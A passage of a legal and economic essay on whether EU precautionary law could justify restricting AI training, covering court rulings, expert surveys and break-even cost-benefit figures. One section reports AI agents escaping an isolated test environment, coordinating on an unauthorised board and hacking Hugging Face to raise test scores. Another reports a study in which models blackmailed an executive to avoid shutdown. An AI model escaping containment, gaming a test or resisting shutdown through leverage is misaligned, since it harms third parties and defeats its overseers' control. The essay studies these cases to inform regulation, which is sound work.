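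France and the Commission appealed, arguing that particle density was a technical matter for the experts. Advocate General Ćapeta, who advised the Court of Justice, recommended overturning the annulment, according to Mondaq's *Titanium dioxide*. The Court nevertheless upheld the annulment on 1 August 2025, holding that judges may check whether an authority ignored a relevant factor that could make its conclusion implausible. But according to Altius, the Court also found that the General Court had exceeded its role by specifying which density the committee should have used.

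This distinction is hard to draw, since it is hard to know that a figure is wrong without some idea of what would be right. The legal scholar Antoine Bailleux reads the Court's distinctions as a sign that it is reluctant to genuinely review for manifest error.

The classification triggered important restrictions but was not a ban, and the suppliers won without showing that it was excessive. The case is relevant to AI because the classification relied on one decisive study. If a regulator based a compute limit mainly on a single evaluation of dangerous capabilities, a developer could challenge the design of that evaluation without having to prove that the model was safe. It might show, for example, that the testers had ignored how much help the model received from other software.

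### How well the pattern holds

The table separates complaints about severity from complaints about evidence and procedure.

| Dispute | Measure | Complaint that it was too severe | Complaint about evidence or procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British beef (1998) | Worldwide export ban | Rejected | Rejected | Upheld |
| Antibiotics (2002) | Withdrawal from animal feed | Rejected | Rejected | Upheld |
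| Neonicotinoids (2018, 2021) | Ban on most outdoor uses and all amateur use | Rejected | Rejected | Upheld |
| Fipronil (2018) | Ban on most uses | Not the reason for annulment | Accepted: no comparison with inaction | Largely annulled |
| Titanium dioxide (2022, 2025) | Classification as a suspected carcinogen | Not the reason for annulment | Accepted: error about particle density | Annulled |

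These are well-known cases rather than a random sample, so they cannot show how often challengers win. For a broader review, Garnett and Parsons searched the EU's legal database and chose 15 laws and judicial decisions for what each could reveal about the use of precaution. For each, they examined how severe the feared harm was, how strong the evidence was, and what action the authority took, including any plan to review it.

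A review of selected laws and court rulings found that judges tended to follow the Commission's 2000 guidance more consistently than lawmakers did, by requiring plausible evidence of a hazard. The level of uncertainty and the size of hazard needed to invoke precaution remained poorly defined. The finding about judges supports the view that they care about evidence, but the sample was too small and selective to show how rarely they find a ban excessive. The review also appeared before the pesticide and titanium dioxide judgments.

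A case on the pesticide chlorpyrifos-methyl fits the pattern. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, EFSA had reported uncertainties about human health, and the judges accepted that the Commission could rely on them. Courts can also rule against permissive decisions. PAN Europe's *EU highest Court declares toxic insecticide cypermethrin illegally re-approved* reports that the Court of Justice found the renewed approval of the insecticide unlawful, after the General Court had dismissed the campaign group's case.

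The fipronil judgment also makes severity and procedure hard to separate. Officials who must compare acting with not acting have to consider whether the measure's benefits justify its drawbacks, which is close to the balancing step of proportionality. But judges check whether officials made the comparison and largely leave the result to them.

The ground of annulment affects what the losing authority can do next. If a court found a training ban too severe, the government would have to choose a milder measure, but if the court objected only to a missing assessment, the government could complete the assessment and adopt the same ban again. That would take time, and developers might train new models in the meantime.

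### Is the review too lax?

The companies argue that limited review makes the necessity step meaningless. Authorities are legally required to choose the least onerous suitable measure, yet the beef judgment discusses the alternatives in only a few lines, and the neonicotinoid judgment allowed a ban on indoor use to protect insects that live outdoors. In their view, a government with respectable scientific evidence can choose almost any restriction.

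Segnana defends the courts' approach. In his view, when scientists cannot settle whether a risk is real, political bodies should decide whether society should bear it. The Court of First Instance gave the same reason in *Pfizer*, where it said that scientific advisers have neither "democratic legitimacy nor political responsibilities", whereas the Commission answers to the European Parliament. Judges who struck down a ban because they would have tolerated more risk would be making the political choice themselves.

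The democratic argument is a good defence of courts that defer on how much risk to accept. It is less convincing on factual questions, such as whether people take indoor insecticides into their gardens, or whether a cheaper measure would work as well. Voters' preferences do not settle those questions, and judges could ask for better evidence without deciding how much risk society should bear. The argument is also stronger for a law that Parliament has passed than for a regulation that the Commission adopts with committees of national officials, as it did for the neonicotinoids.

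Garnett and Parsons cite a study that bears on whether lax review leads to bad bans. Of 88 supposed false alarms, all but four turned out to be real risks or cases where the evidence was still unsettled. Combining those two groups may make the record look better than it is, because an unsettled case could still prove to be a false alarm. A long ban on AI training could remain in the unsettled group indefinitely, since it would prevent some of the experiments that might show whether the danger was real.

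## Is AI catastrophe more than a hypothetical risk?

To restrict AI as a precaution, an authority must show more than a hypothetical risk, which in EU case law means a risk based on conjecture without scientific support. The evidence on AI catastrophe is uneven. Investigators have documented AI agents breaking out of a test environment and attacking another company, but nobody has yet seen an AI system cause mass death or permanently escape human control.

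### The bar in *Alpharma*

The fullest statement of the standard is in paragraphs 152 to 176 of *Alpharma*, the 2002 judgment on antibiotics in animal feed. The Court of First Instance held that an authority may act without conclusive evidence that a risk is real or of how serious the harm would be, but may not act on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". The risk must appear "adequately backed up by the scientific data available at the time".

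The court ruled out conjecture partly because no study could prove that an antibiotic in feed, or any other additive, poses no risk now or later. If an authority could act on the mere possibility of harm, it could ban any additive it liked.

Under the judgment, the political authority sets the critical probability threshold described in *Bayer*. When setting it, the authority may also consider how concrete the risk looks given present knowledge. Scientists assess how likely and how serious the harm is, as far as the data allow.

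The parties disagreed about whether that assessment has to quantify the risk. The Council and the Commission argued that it does not. The court did not explicitly adopt their argument, but it held that an authority may act on an incomplete assessment, at very short notice if necessary, because a full one might require long research. It also required that the assessment enable the authority to judge whether the risk exceeds the threshold. An authority therefore doesn't need a percentage, but it does need some basis for saying that the harm is too likely given how bad it would be. For a sweetener, two animal studies and a few unexplained hospital cases might be enough, but it is less clear what would be enough for AI.

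Judges look at what the authority knew, or should have known, when it acted. A government that banned the training of large models in 2023 would have had to defend the ban mainly with theoretical arguments, surveys and laboratory tests. A government acting now could also cite the incidents of 2026.

### The Kalkar reactor

Two decisions of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court deal directly with harm that is very large and very unlikely. They do not bind EU judges, but they explain more fully than *Alpharma* how to distinguish danger from speculation.

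The Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) concerned a fast breeder reactor, which produces plutonium as well as electricity. A farmer with land within a mile of the site challenged the first construction permit, and the lower court asked whether parliament should have set more precise criteria for such reactors. The Constitutional Court upheld the Atomic Energy Act, which let officials license a plant even though nobody could rule out an accident with absolute certainty. But the accident probability they accepted had to be lower "as the type and consequences of harm become more serious".

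Officials could grant a licence only if they could practically rule out damage to life, health and property, based on current science and technology. The remaining uncertainty, called residual risk, lies beyond the "threshold of practical rationality", and citizens must bear it as a "socially acceptable burden" (as translated in *Constitution and Laws*, an overview by Germany's environment ministry, BMUV).

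Nobody disputed that a reactor contains something deadly, so the farmer did not have to prove it. The argument was about whether engineers could control it. The Court also expected the state to keep looking for dangers, and said that parliament would have to act again if the responsible politicians saw some probability of them.

Germany's response to the Fukushima accident shows how such a reassessment can happen. Kersten (2012), in *A Farewell to Residual Risk*, recounts that an ethics commission told the government in May 2011 that the accident had changed how people perceived the risks of nuclear power, partly because it happened in a technically advanced country, but had not changed the risks themselves. Parliament then sped up the phase-out of nuclear power. A danger that German law had treated as residual for decades became a reason to close power stations.

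### Black holes at CERN

The complainant in the Federal Constitutional Court's *2 BvR 2502/08* (2010) had a harder task than the farmer. She was a German citizen living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. She feared that CERN's new particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, would create tiny black holes that would grow and destroy the Earth, at worst in less than five years. She wanted the courts to make Germany, a member of CERN, press for a limit on the collider's energy until someone had disproved the danger empirically.

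The Court first set out a standard that seemed to favour her. The greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act, and scientists must be able to practically exclude harm of apocalyptic proportions. If experts discuss an intelligible way such harm could occur, or at least cannot fully exclude it, the state must take precautions. Hypothetical chains of cause and effect that give no ground for reasonable doubt are only residual risk.

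She lost because she had not shown that there was a danger. Most physicists had several separate reasons to think the collider was safe. Theory predicted that any tiny black holes would evaporate at once. Even if they did not, cosmic rays had always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere without doing harm, and certain dense stars could not exist if tiny black holes could consume them. The dissenting scientists claimed only that nobody had refuted their models. According to the news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), the Court found her "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about".

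Under the Federal Constitutional Court's ruling, a warning can oblige the state to respond only if the person giving it answers the known counterarguments at a competent technical level and does not rely on ideas that contradict the established knowledge of the field. Others must also be able to check the proposed causes independently. Some of the woman's supporting ideas had never appeared in a scientific publication. Isolated warnings are not enough, and these requirements apply however large the feared harm is. Otherwise, the court reasoned, people could stop any research project by predicting that it would cause a disaster.

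This test applied because the woman was trying to force a reluctant government to act. A government that chose to restrict AI would face the more lenient test in *Alpharma*. The collider criteria are still useful for sorting warnings about AI. Those warnings start from a stronger position than hers, since most AI researchers do not regard catastrophe as refuted. AI also has no equivalent of the cosmic-ray evidence, because machines more capable than people do not occur in nature.

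### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes what happened. OpenAI was testing how well the models could exploit vulnerable software, in what it called a "highly isolated environment". The models could reach one internal service, which was used to download approved software. They found a previously unknown flaw in it, broke into other OpenAI systems and reached the open internet. They then broke into Hugging Face and took information that raised their scores on the test. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

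The evaluation organisation METR later examined the agents' behaviour with a contractor from the safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) used the board and about 700 joined the attack, according to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). OpenAI missed several chances to notice, the earliest in late May.

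Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, calls this the first documented case of an AI agent escaping its test environment and attacking another company's working systems. Smaller escapes had preceded it. Booth reports that OpenAI had just revealed that it had shut down another internal system that had left its sandbox. In April, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access, which the company discovered after the model emailed a researcher. There may be more such cases, because laws in California and New York require developers to report only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

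A court would readily accept that AI agents can defeat containment and take serious actions that their operators did not authorise. The incident is much weaker evidence that the remaining steps to catastrophe would follow, because the immediate damage was limited, the agents were pursuing a test score, and OpenAI eventually intervened.

A developer could also blame poor engineering. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told Booth that an environment connected to a download service was never truly sealed, and that nuclear plants often physically disconnect high-risk systems from the internet. If she is right, stricter isolation might be a less restrictive alternative to a pause or a ban. That would bear on whether a pause or ban is necessary, but it would not make the risk hypothetical. Poor isolation was also not the only problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and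 the road ahead* (2026) discusses both gaps in the company's safeguards and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

### Misuse and mass death

The claim that misuse of AI could cause a catastrophe is easier to defend in court because researchers can examine most of the causal steps separately. For an engineered pandemic, someone must want to kill on a huge scale, an AI model must give them help they could not easily get elsewhere, they must make and release a working pathogen, and the disease must spread. There is historical evidence on motive and spread. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons before it attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, and COVID-19 showed how fast a new virus can travel.

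Developers and outside researchers have tested whether AI models can help people make biological weapons. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) compared AI models with expert virologists on difficult questions about laboratory work. The experts averaged about 22% on questions matched to their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, says several developers took similar steps in 2025.

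Some evidence points the other way. In a RAND study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked teams to plan an imaginary attack. Teams with a language model and the internet did not produce significantly more workable plans than teams with the internet alone. The models tested are long out of date, but answering questions about an experiment is still not the same as carrying it out.

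On its own, a developer's statement that it "could not rule out" a danger is weak evidence. It resembles the dissenting physicists' claim that nobody had refuted their models. The virology scores are better evidence because they measure an ability that an attacker would need. Evidence is still missing on how much AI help would improve a real attacker's chances in the laboratory. The Council had a similar gap in its evidence when it withdrew the antibiotics.

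A developer's decision to withhold a model is limited evidence that the model is dangerous. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse. It released the model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Companies can be too cautious, and some may like the publicity of having a model that seems dangerous. A regulator would do better to cite the test results behind such a decision than the decision itself.

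### Loss of control and extinction

The theoretical argument that people could permanently lose control of AI starts with the fact that developers train a model instead of writing out its aims, so it may end up pursuing something they did not intend. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference, so a capable enough system would tend to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Philosophers call this tendency instrumental convergence, and it might leave people unable to stop the system.

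Experiments support parts of the argument. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a study for Anthropic, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models control of email accounts at fictional companies. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and they reported no evidence of such behaviour in real use.

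A court might treat this test like a study of rats given very high doses, which shows that an effect is possible but gives little evidence about ordinary conditions. In the titanium dioxide case, one mistake in interpreting such a study was enough to undo the classification. The Hugging Face break-in is better evidence, because nobody had designed the test to provoke it.

The argument about what would happen after the escape is extrapolation. The system would have to keep running while people searched for it, obtain computers and money, defeat governments' efforts to shut it down, and do harm from which humanity could not recover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded in February that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this, although they were improving in relevant ways, such as working autonomously. The Hugging Face break-in happened after the report, but it did not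 test whether the agents could survive a determined effort to stop them.

Modest disagreements about each step compound into very large disagreements about the outcome. Suppose all four of those things must happen. Someone who gives each an even chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, puts the overall chance at 1 in 16, while someone who gives each a 1-in-10 chance puts it at 1 in 10,000.

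### What the surveys measure

The largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In late 2023, some of them estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. Others answered a narrower question, about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%.

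Those answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so cannot be more likely than all of the ways combined. Different people answered the two questions, which may explain some of the gap, but the wording also seems to have affected the answers. Only about 15% of the invited researchers took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond.

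In *Forecasting Existential Risks*, Karger and colleagues (2023) used a more demanding method, in which 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events, debated their forecasts for several months in 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and about 2%. The gap between the two groups barely narrowed over the months of debate.

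*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the main arguments for concern. Many of the experts were therefore concerned without knowing this argument, and some of the unconcerned experts may not have known it either.

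All of these surveys predate the incidents of 2026, and they record opinions, whereas *Alpharma* calls for scientific data. They would still help a regulator answer the charge that it had relied on isolated warnings of the kind the Federal Constitutional Court dismissed, but they would be a poor basis for claiming that the probability of extinction is 5%.

### Can anyone estimate the probability?

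The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from thousands of earlier fires, but no set of past events resembles humanity losing control to AI, and there is no tested theory for calculating the probability. Forecasters have to rely on personal judgment, and nobody can check how good they are at predicting events of this kind. Fifty years without a catastrophe, for example, would seem to confirm both a 1% estimate and a 0.01% estimate.

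A developer's lawyer could make a serious argument under *Alpharma* that if nobody can estimate the probability of catastrophe, officials cannot know whether it exceeds the critical threshold, so their ban rests on conjecture even if they cite a precise figure. The lawyer could add that the data come from today's models, whereas the ban is meant to stop future ones.

The argument works well against a government that relies on a survey median. It is weaker against one that relies on tests and incidents, because *Alpharma* does not require a number, and tests and incidents are still evidence without one. A regulator could reason that models already outscore specialists on questions about laboratory work, that their abilities are growing, and that the harm could be enormous. That is enough to compare the danger with other biological risks that the law controls.

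Disagreement among experts would not win the case for the developer either. The Council won in *Pfizer* after departing from its own scientific committee's conclusion, and under the Commission's guidance officials should take account of credible minority views. Judges ask whether the evidence can support the authority's reasoning, and it may do so even if most scientists would have reasoned differently.

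But these replies are much weaker for extinction. With antibiotics, scientists had seen both resistant bacteria and infected patients, and were unsure how often one led to the other. There is no data on the last steps towards extinction through loss of control. A regulator can say that escapes have happened and that models are becoming more capable, but it has little basis for judging whether the remaining steps are likely or close to impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor still support government action. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they favour policies that make society more resilient and reduce the uncertainty, which are easier to defend without agreement on a probability.

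### Which claims would probably pass

The risk that AI agents escape their operators' control and attack other organisations would count as more than hypothetical, because it has happened. A regulator could reasonably infer that similar behaviour in a hospital or a power grid might kill people.

The risk of mass death through misuse of AI would probably also count as more than hypothetical. A regulator would not have to wait for an attack before acting, but it would need a proper scientific assessment that addressed the evidence against the risk, including the RAND result and the difficulty of laboratory work.

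Permanent loss of control is doubtful, and extinction more so. A regulator that relied on survey medians and thought experiments would come close to the conjecture that *Alpharma* excludes. It would have a better chance in court if it began with the observed escapes, asked independent scientists to examine each further step, and admitted which steps were extrapolation. The courts' limited review would help the regulator, since a challenger would have to show a manifest error in that assessment. Even so, no EU court appears to have accepted a precautionary measure against a harm whose final steps were so far from anything scientists had observed.

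A cautious government would therefore build its case on mass death through misuse and mention extinction only as a supporting argument. But evidence about biological weapons mainly supports safeguards against biological weapons. If the government then banned the training of all large models, a judge could ask why it had not simply required developers to remove the dangerous knowledge or restrict access to it.

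## How likely must catastrophe be to justify a given cost?

A government with enough evidence to act against AI catastrophe still has to decide how heavy a burden the risk can justify. Nobody can reliably measure the probability of catastrophe, but economists can calculate a policy's break-even probability, which is how likely catastrophe would have to be for the policy's expected benefit to equal its cost.

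Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, applied the same method to the roughly $75 billion a year that the United States added to its domestic counterterrorism budget after the September 2001 attacks. They assumed that the extra money halved the risk, and put the damage from an attack like the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing at $500 million. The spending would then break even only if terrorists would otherwise have carried out 300 such attacks a year. Investigators had found 54 Islamist plots or attacks in twelve years, most of them small, so Mueller and Stewart concluded that the increase was too large. They could see that 300 attacks a year was implausible without knowing the true number. The threshold is just as easy to calculate for AI catastrophe, but it is harder to judge whether the risk exceeds it because there is no comparable record.

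### The formula

Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe over some period if the government does nothing, and *L* the loss if it happens. The expected loss is *p × L*. A measure that removes a share *r* of the risk reduces the expected loss by *r × p × L*, so it is worth its cost *C* if that amount is at least as large as *C*. Setting the two equal and solving for *p* gives the break-even probability:

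*p\* = C / (r × L)*

The threshold rises with the measure's cost. It falls if the measure is more effective or the catastrophe would be worse.

The following figures are illustrative, and all cover the same ten years. The EU has about 450 million residents, and the example values each life at €4 million. Economists base such values on what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay €400 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay €4 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, a catastrophe that killed everyone in the EU would cost €1.8 × 10¹⁵, roughly a hundred times the EU's annual output.

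| Measure | Cost (*C*) | Share of risk removed (*r*) | Break-even probability (*p\**) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | €50 million | 1% | 0.0003% (1 in 360,000) |
| Licensing | €10 billion | 10% | 0.006% (1 in 18,000) |
| Training ban | €1 trillion | 30% | 0.19% (1 in 540) |

For the ban, *r × L* is 0.3 × 1.8 × 10¹⁵, or €540 trillion, and dividing €1 trillion by this gives about 0.19%. The example assumes the ban removes only 30% of the risk because existing models would remain and developers outside the EU could keep training new ones.

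The thresholds are low because the assumed loss is the death of everyone in the EU. If an engineered pandemic killed a tenth of the EU's residents, *L* would be a tenth as large and every threshold would be ten times as high, so the threshold for the ban would be 1.9%. The evidence for mass death through misuse is better than the evidence for extinction, but a government relying on the risk of mass death would need a higher probability to justify the same measure.

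The share of risk removed is probably the hardest input to estimate. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) borrows a scenario in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, removing about 47% of the risk. If licensing worked that well, its threshold in the EU example would fall to about 0.001%, and there would be no reason to choose a ban that cost more and removed less. But the scenario's figures are its writers' judgments. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents a model in which a pause combined with safety work lowers the probability by 21 to 68 percentage points, depending on the version, while rules that delay development only at a late stage do not lower it. A badly designed measure could increase the risk, for example by moving training to less careful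 developers, and then no probability of catastrophe would justify it.

### Comparing a ban with licensing

The ban's threshold of 0.19% comes from comparing it with doing nothing. A government that could choose licensing should also ask what the ban would add. It would cost another €990 billion and remove a further 20 percentage points of the risk:

*€990 billion / (0.2 × €1.8 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.28%*

Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 0.2%. The ban would prevent an expected loss of €1.08 trillion at a cost of €1 trillion, a net gain of €80 billion. Licensing would prevent an expected loss of €360 billion at a cost of €10 billion, a net gain of €350 billion. Licensing is therefore the better choice, even though the ban's expected benefit exceeds its cost. The ban becomes the better choice only when the probability exceeds 0.28%.

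Forecasters disagree enough to change which policy is justified. Karger and colleagues collected forecasts of the chance of extinction by 2100. Spread evenly over the years, these come to about 0.4% per decade for the median AI expert and 0.05% for the median superforecaster. The experts' figure would justify the ban in this example, while the superforecasters' would justify only licensing. Both forecasts may be unreliable, but a regulator could defend licensing without deciding which group was right.

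The legal necessity step also compares a measure with milder ones, but only with those that would protect equally well. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 1% and the government's chosen level of protection is a risk of no more than 0.8%. Licensing would leave a risk of 0.9%, which is too high, while the ban would leave 0.7%. The ban would therefore be legally necessary, whether or not the extra protection was worth €990 billion. If the government had chosen to tolerate a risk of up to 0.95%, licensing would be enough and the ban unnecessary.

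The legal and economic tests give the same result when a milder, cheaper measure removes as much risk as the ban, because the ban's extra burden then adds no protection. The results can differ when the milder measure is slightly less protective but much cheaper. An economist would weigh the lost protection against the savings, but a court could consider that trade-off only at the balancing step, where EU judges rarely overturn a measure.

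### How much to spend on safety

The best-known published calculations concern spending on safety rather than legal restrictions. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts with the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP) per person. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

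In Jones's baseline model, AI poses a one-time extinction risk of 1% at the end of a decade. Even unlimited spending could remove only half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including extinction risks between 0% and 2%. The optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations. In 33% of them, the best choice was to spend nothing, because the risk was low, the spending was ineffective, or both. By Jones's approximate formula, with the other baseline values unchanged, the break-even risk is about 0.3%, below which no spending is worthwhile.

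Jones assumes that society will develop AI anyway and that safety spending will not slow its development. The model therefore supports a large research budget, but it cannot show that a ban is worthwhile because it leaves out what people would lose without AI.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply ordinary American cost-benefit analysis to a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They estimate that the package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that it would lower the risk of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest of the official values they cite, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They discount this by 7% a year, as if all the benefits came at the end of the decade,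 and still get $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive.

On those assumptions, the package would break even if it lowered the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley put the total risk at about 1.85% per decade, so the package would have to remove only about 3% of it. But the 0.1-point reduction is their judgment, and they defend it mainly by arguing that it would be easy to achieve. AI safety and governance also account for at most $10 billion of the cost, so the result for the whole package is weak evidence of whether the AI measures would work.

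### The benefits of AI

The cost of a ban includes the lost benefits of models that developers would otherwise have trained. Suppose the ban in the EU example delayed medical advances that would have saved a million lives over the decade. At €4 million each, those lives add €4 trillion to *C*, and the ban's threshold rises from 0.19% to about 0.9%. To justify the ban over licensing, which causes no such delay in this example, the probability of catastrophe would have to be about 1.4%.

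In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes this reasoning much further. About 170,000 people die every day, and he supposes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure ageing. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live about another 1,400 years on average, compared with about 40 now. Launching superintelligence would then increase the life expectancy of people alive today as long as its chance of killing everyone was below 97%. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

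These figures compare launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. When Bostrom also considers delaying the launch while researchers make AI safer, the best delay is usually less than ten years, though it is longer if the initial risk is very high and safety research progresses slowly. The model therefore supports a temporary pause in some cases, but rarely a permanent ban.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a very different result by counting faster economic growth, instead of longer lives, as AI's benefit. In their baseline, AI raises growth to 30% a year but may cause immediate extinction, and society should develop it only if that risk is below 0.28%. This figure matches the threshold for choosing a ban over licensing only by coincidence. The tolerable risk depends heavily on how quickly additional wealth loses its value as people get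 richer. It rises to 45% if wealth loses value somewhat more slowly than in the baseline and falls to about 0.001% if wealth loses value somewhat faster.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarizes an earlier paper by Jones that helps explain the disagreement. According to the summary, explosive growth outweighs extinction risk only if additional wealth keeps much of its value or people expect to live much longer. A rich person gains little from becoming ten times richer but a great deal from living twice as long, so the case against a ban is much stronger if advanced AI would greatly extend life than if it would mainly make people wealthier.

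### Whose lives count

The EU example counts only people now living in the EU. Adding one future generation of the same size would double *L* and halve every threshold. In Jones's model, a similar change raises optimal spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP, partly because a newborn has more years to lose than a 40-year-old.

Counting future lives can make the loss much larger. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an analysis of the litigation over CERN's particle collider, values about 6 billion people at $5 million each, for a loss of $3 × 10¹⁶. It also counts future lives, at $129,000 for each year a person would have lived. Over another million years with the same population, the loss would be about 26,000 times as large. If *L* in the EU example grew in the same proportion, a probability of about 1 in 14 million would justify the training ban.

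The paper also criticises the American judge Richard Posner for valuing each life at only $50,000 on the grounds that a collider disaster was so unlikely. It objects that a lower risk of death does not make a life worth less. Using €50,000 per life in the EU example would raise the ban's threshold sharply, to about 15%.

Discounting reduces the weight given to future lives. At 3% a year, a life saved a century from now counts for about a nineteenth as much as one saved today, and lives in the distant future barely affect the result. Many philosophers reject discounting lives this way because a person's date of birth seems irrelevant to the value of their life.

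### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

The main objection to the formula is that a large enough *L* can justify almost anything. Someone who counts trillions of future people could defend a worldwide training ban, or a ban on most biological research, by pointing to a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction. Philosophers call the underlying view fanaticism. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) describes it as the view that, for any bad outcome, a tiny chance of some more extreme disaster is worse.

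Fanaticism is hard to reject without accepting something else that seems wrong. Beckstead and Thomas prove in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive. Reckless theories recommend giving up a guaranteed good, however large, for an arbitrarily small chance of an enormous gain. Timid theories let someone turn down the chance of a gain, whatever its size, because accepting it would be very slightly riskier. Non-transitive theories allow one option to be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

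If governments ignored every probability below some cut-off, their decisions would depend on how they grouped the risks. If the cut-off were one in a million and each of a thousand new models carried a risk of one in two million, a regulator could dismiss the risk from each model while accepting a combined risk of about one in 2,000.

Shulman and Thornley would avoid the problem in practice by basing government policy on what citizens are willing to pay, mostly for their own safety. They argue that voters would not accept extreme sacrifices for the sake of people who may never exist. They also expect little loss of safety, because the most effective measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and later ones add less. In their illustration, either of two measures against engineered pandemics would cut a 1% risk to 0.5%, but adding the other would cut it by only another 0.25 points.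 This reply limits what a democratic government should do but does not settle whether fanaticism is true.

A ban on AI could also lead to catastrophe. Bostrom points out that superintelligence might protect humanity from other dangers, such as new biological weapons. Anyone who counts trillions of future people as a possible loss from AI should also count them as a possible loss from banning it. The case for a ban then depends on whether the ban would lower the total risk of extinction, and a tiny probability of AI catastrophe is not enough to show that it would.

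EU law has a partial answer in its rule against regulating hypothetical risks. Under *Alpharma*, multiplying an invented probability by trillions of lives would not make up for the probability's lack of scientific support. The rule would not exclude a tiny probability that did have scientific support. For example, astronomers can estimate the chance of a large asteroid strike from craters and telescope surveys, and a government would still have to decide how much to spend on preventing one.

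## Do legal balancing and cost-benefit analysis part ways when harm is irreversible?

The break-even calculation requires a price for each life and a probability to compare with the threshold. Judges at the balancing step usually have no price and often no probability, yet they must still weigh one interest, such as the freedom to run a business, against another, such as public health. Lawyers and economists often reach the same answer, but irreversible harm makes disagreement more likely because nobody can correct a mistake afterwards and some people deny that any sum of money could represent the loss.

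### Balancing without a common unit

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that judges who weigh interests do so either arbitrarily or out of habit. The legal theorist Alexy (2003) replies in *On Balancing and Subsumption* that balancing has a rational structure, visible in the decisions of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. In one case, the Court held that requiring health warnings on tobacco products interfered only lightly with producers' freedom to pursue their trade. Because smoking is a grave danger to health, the Court found the requirement obviously justified. Alexy adds that a total ban on tobacco would be a serious interference.

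Judges can use the same grades without monetary or statistical data. The satirical magazine *Titanic* called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and later a "cripple", and a lower court ordered it to pay 12,000 marks in damages. The Constitutional Court treated the award as a serious interference with free expression. It found that "born murderer", in its satirical context, did moderate harm at most, which could not justify damages. It let the damages for "cripple" stand because that insult seriously violated the officer's rights.

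Alexy uses numbers to make this reasoning explicit:

*weight of the right = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)*

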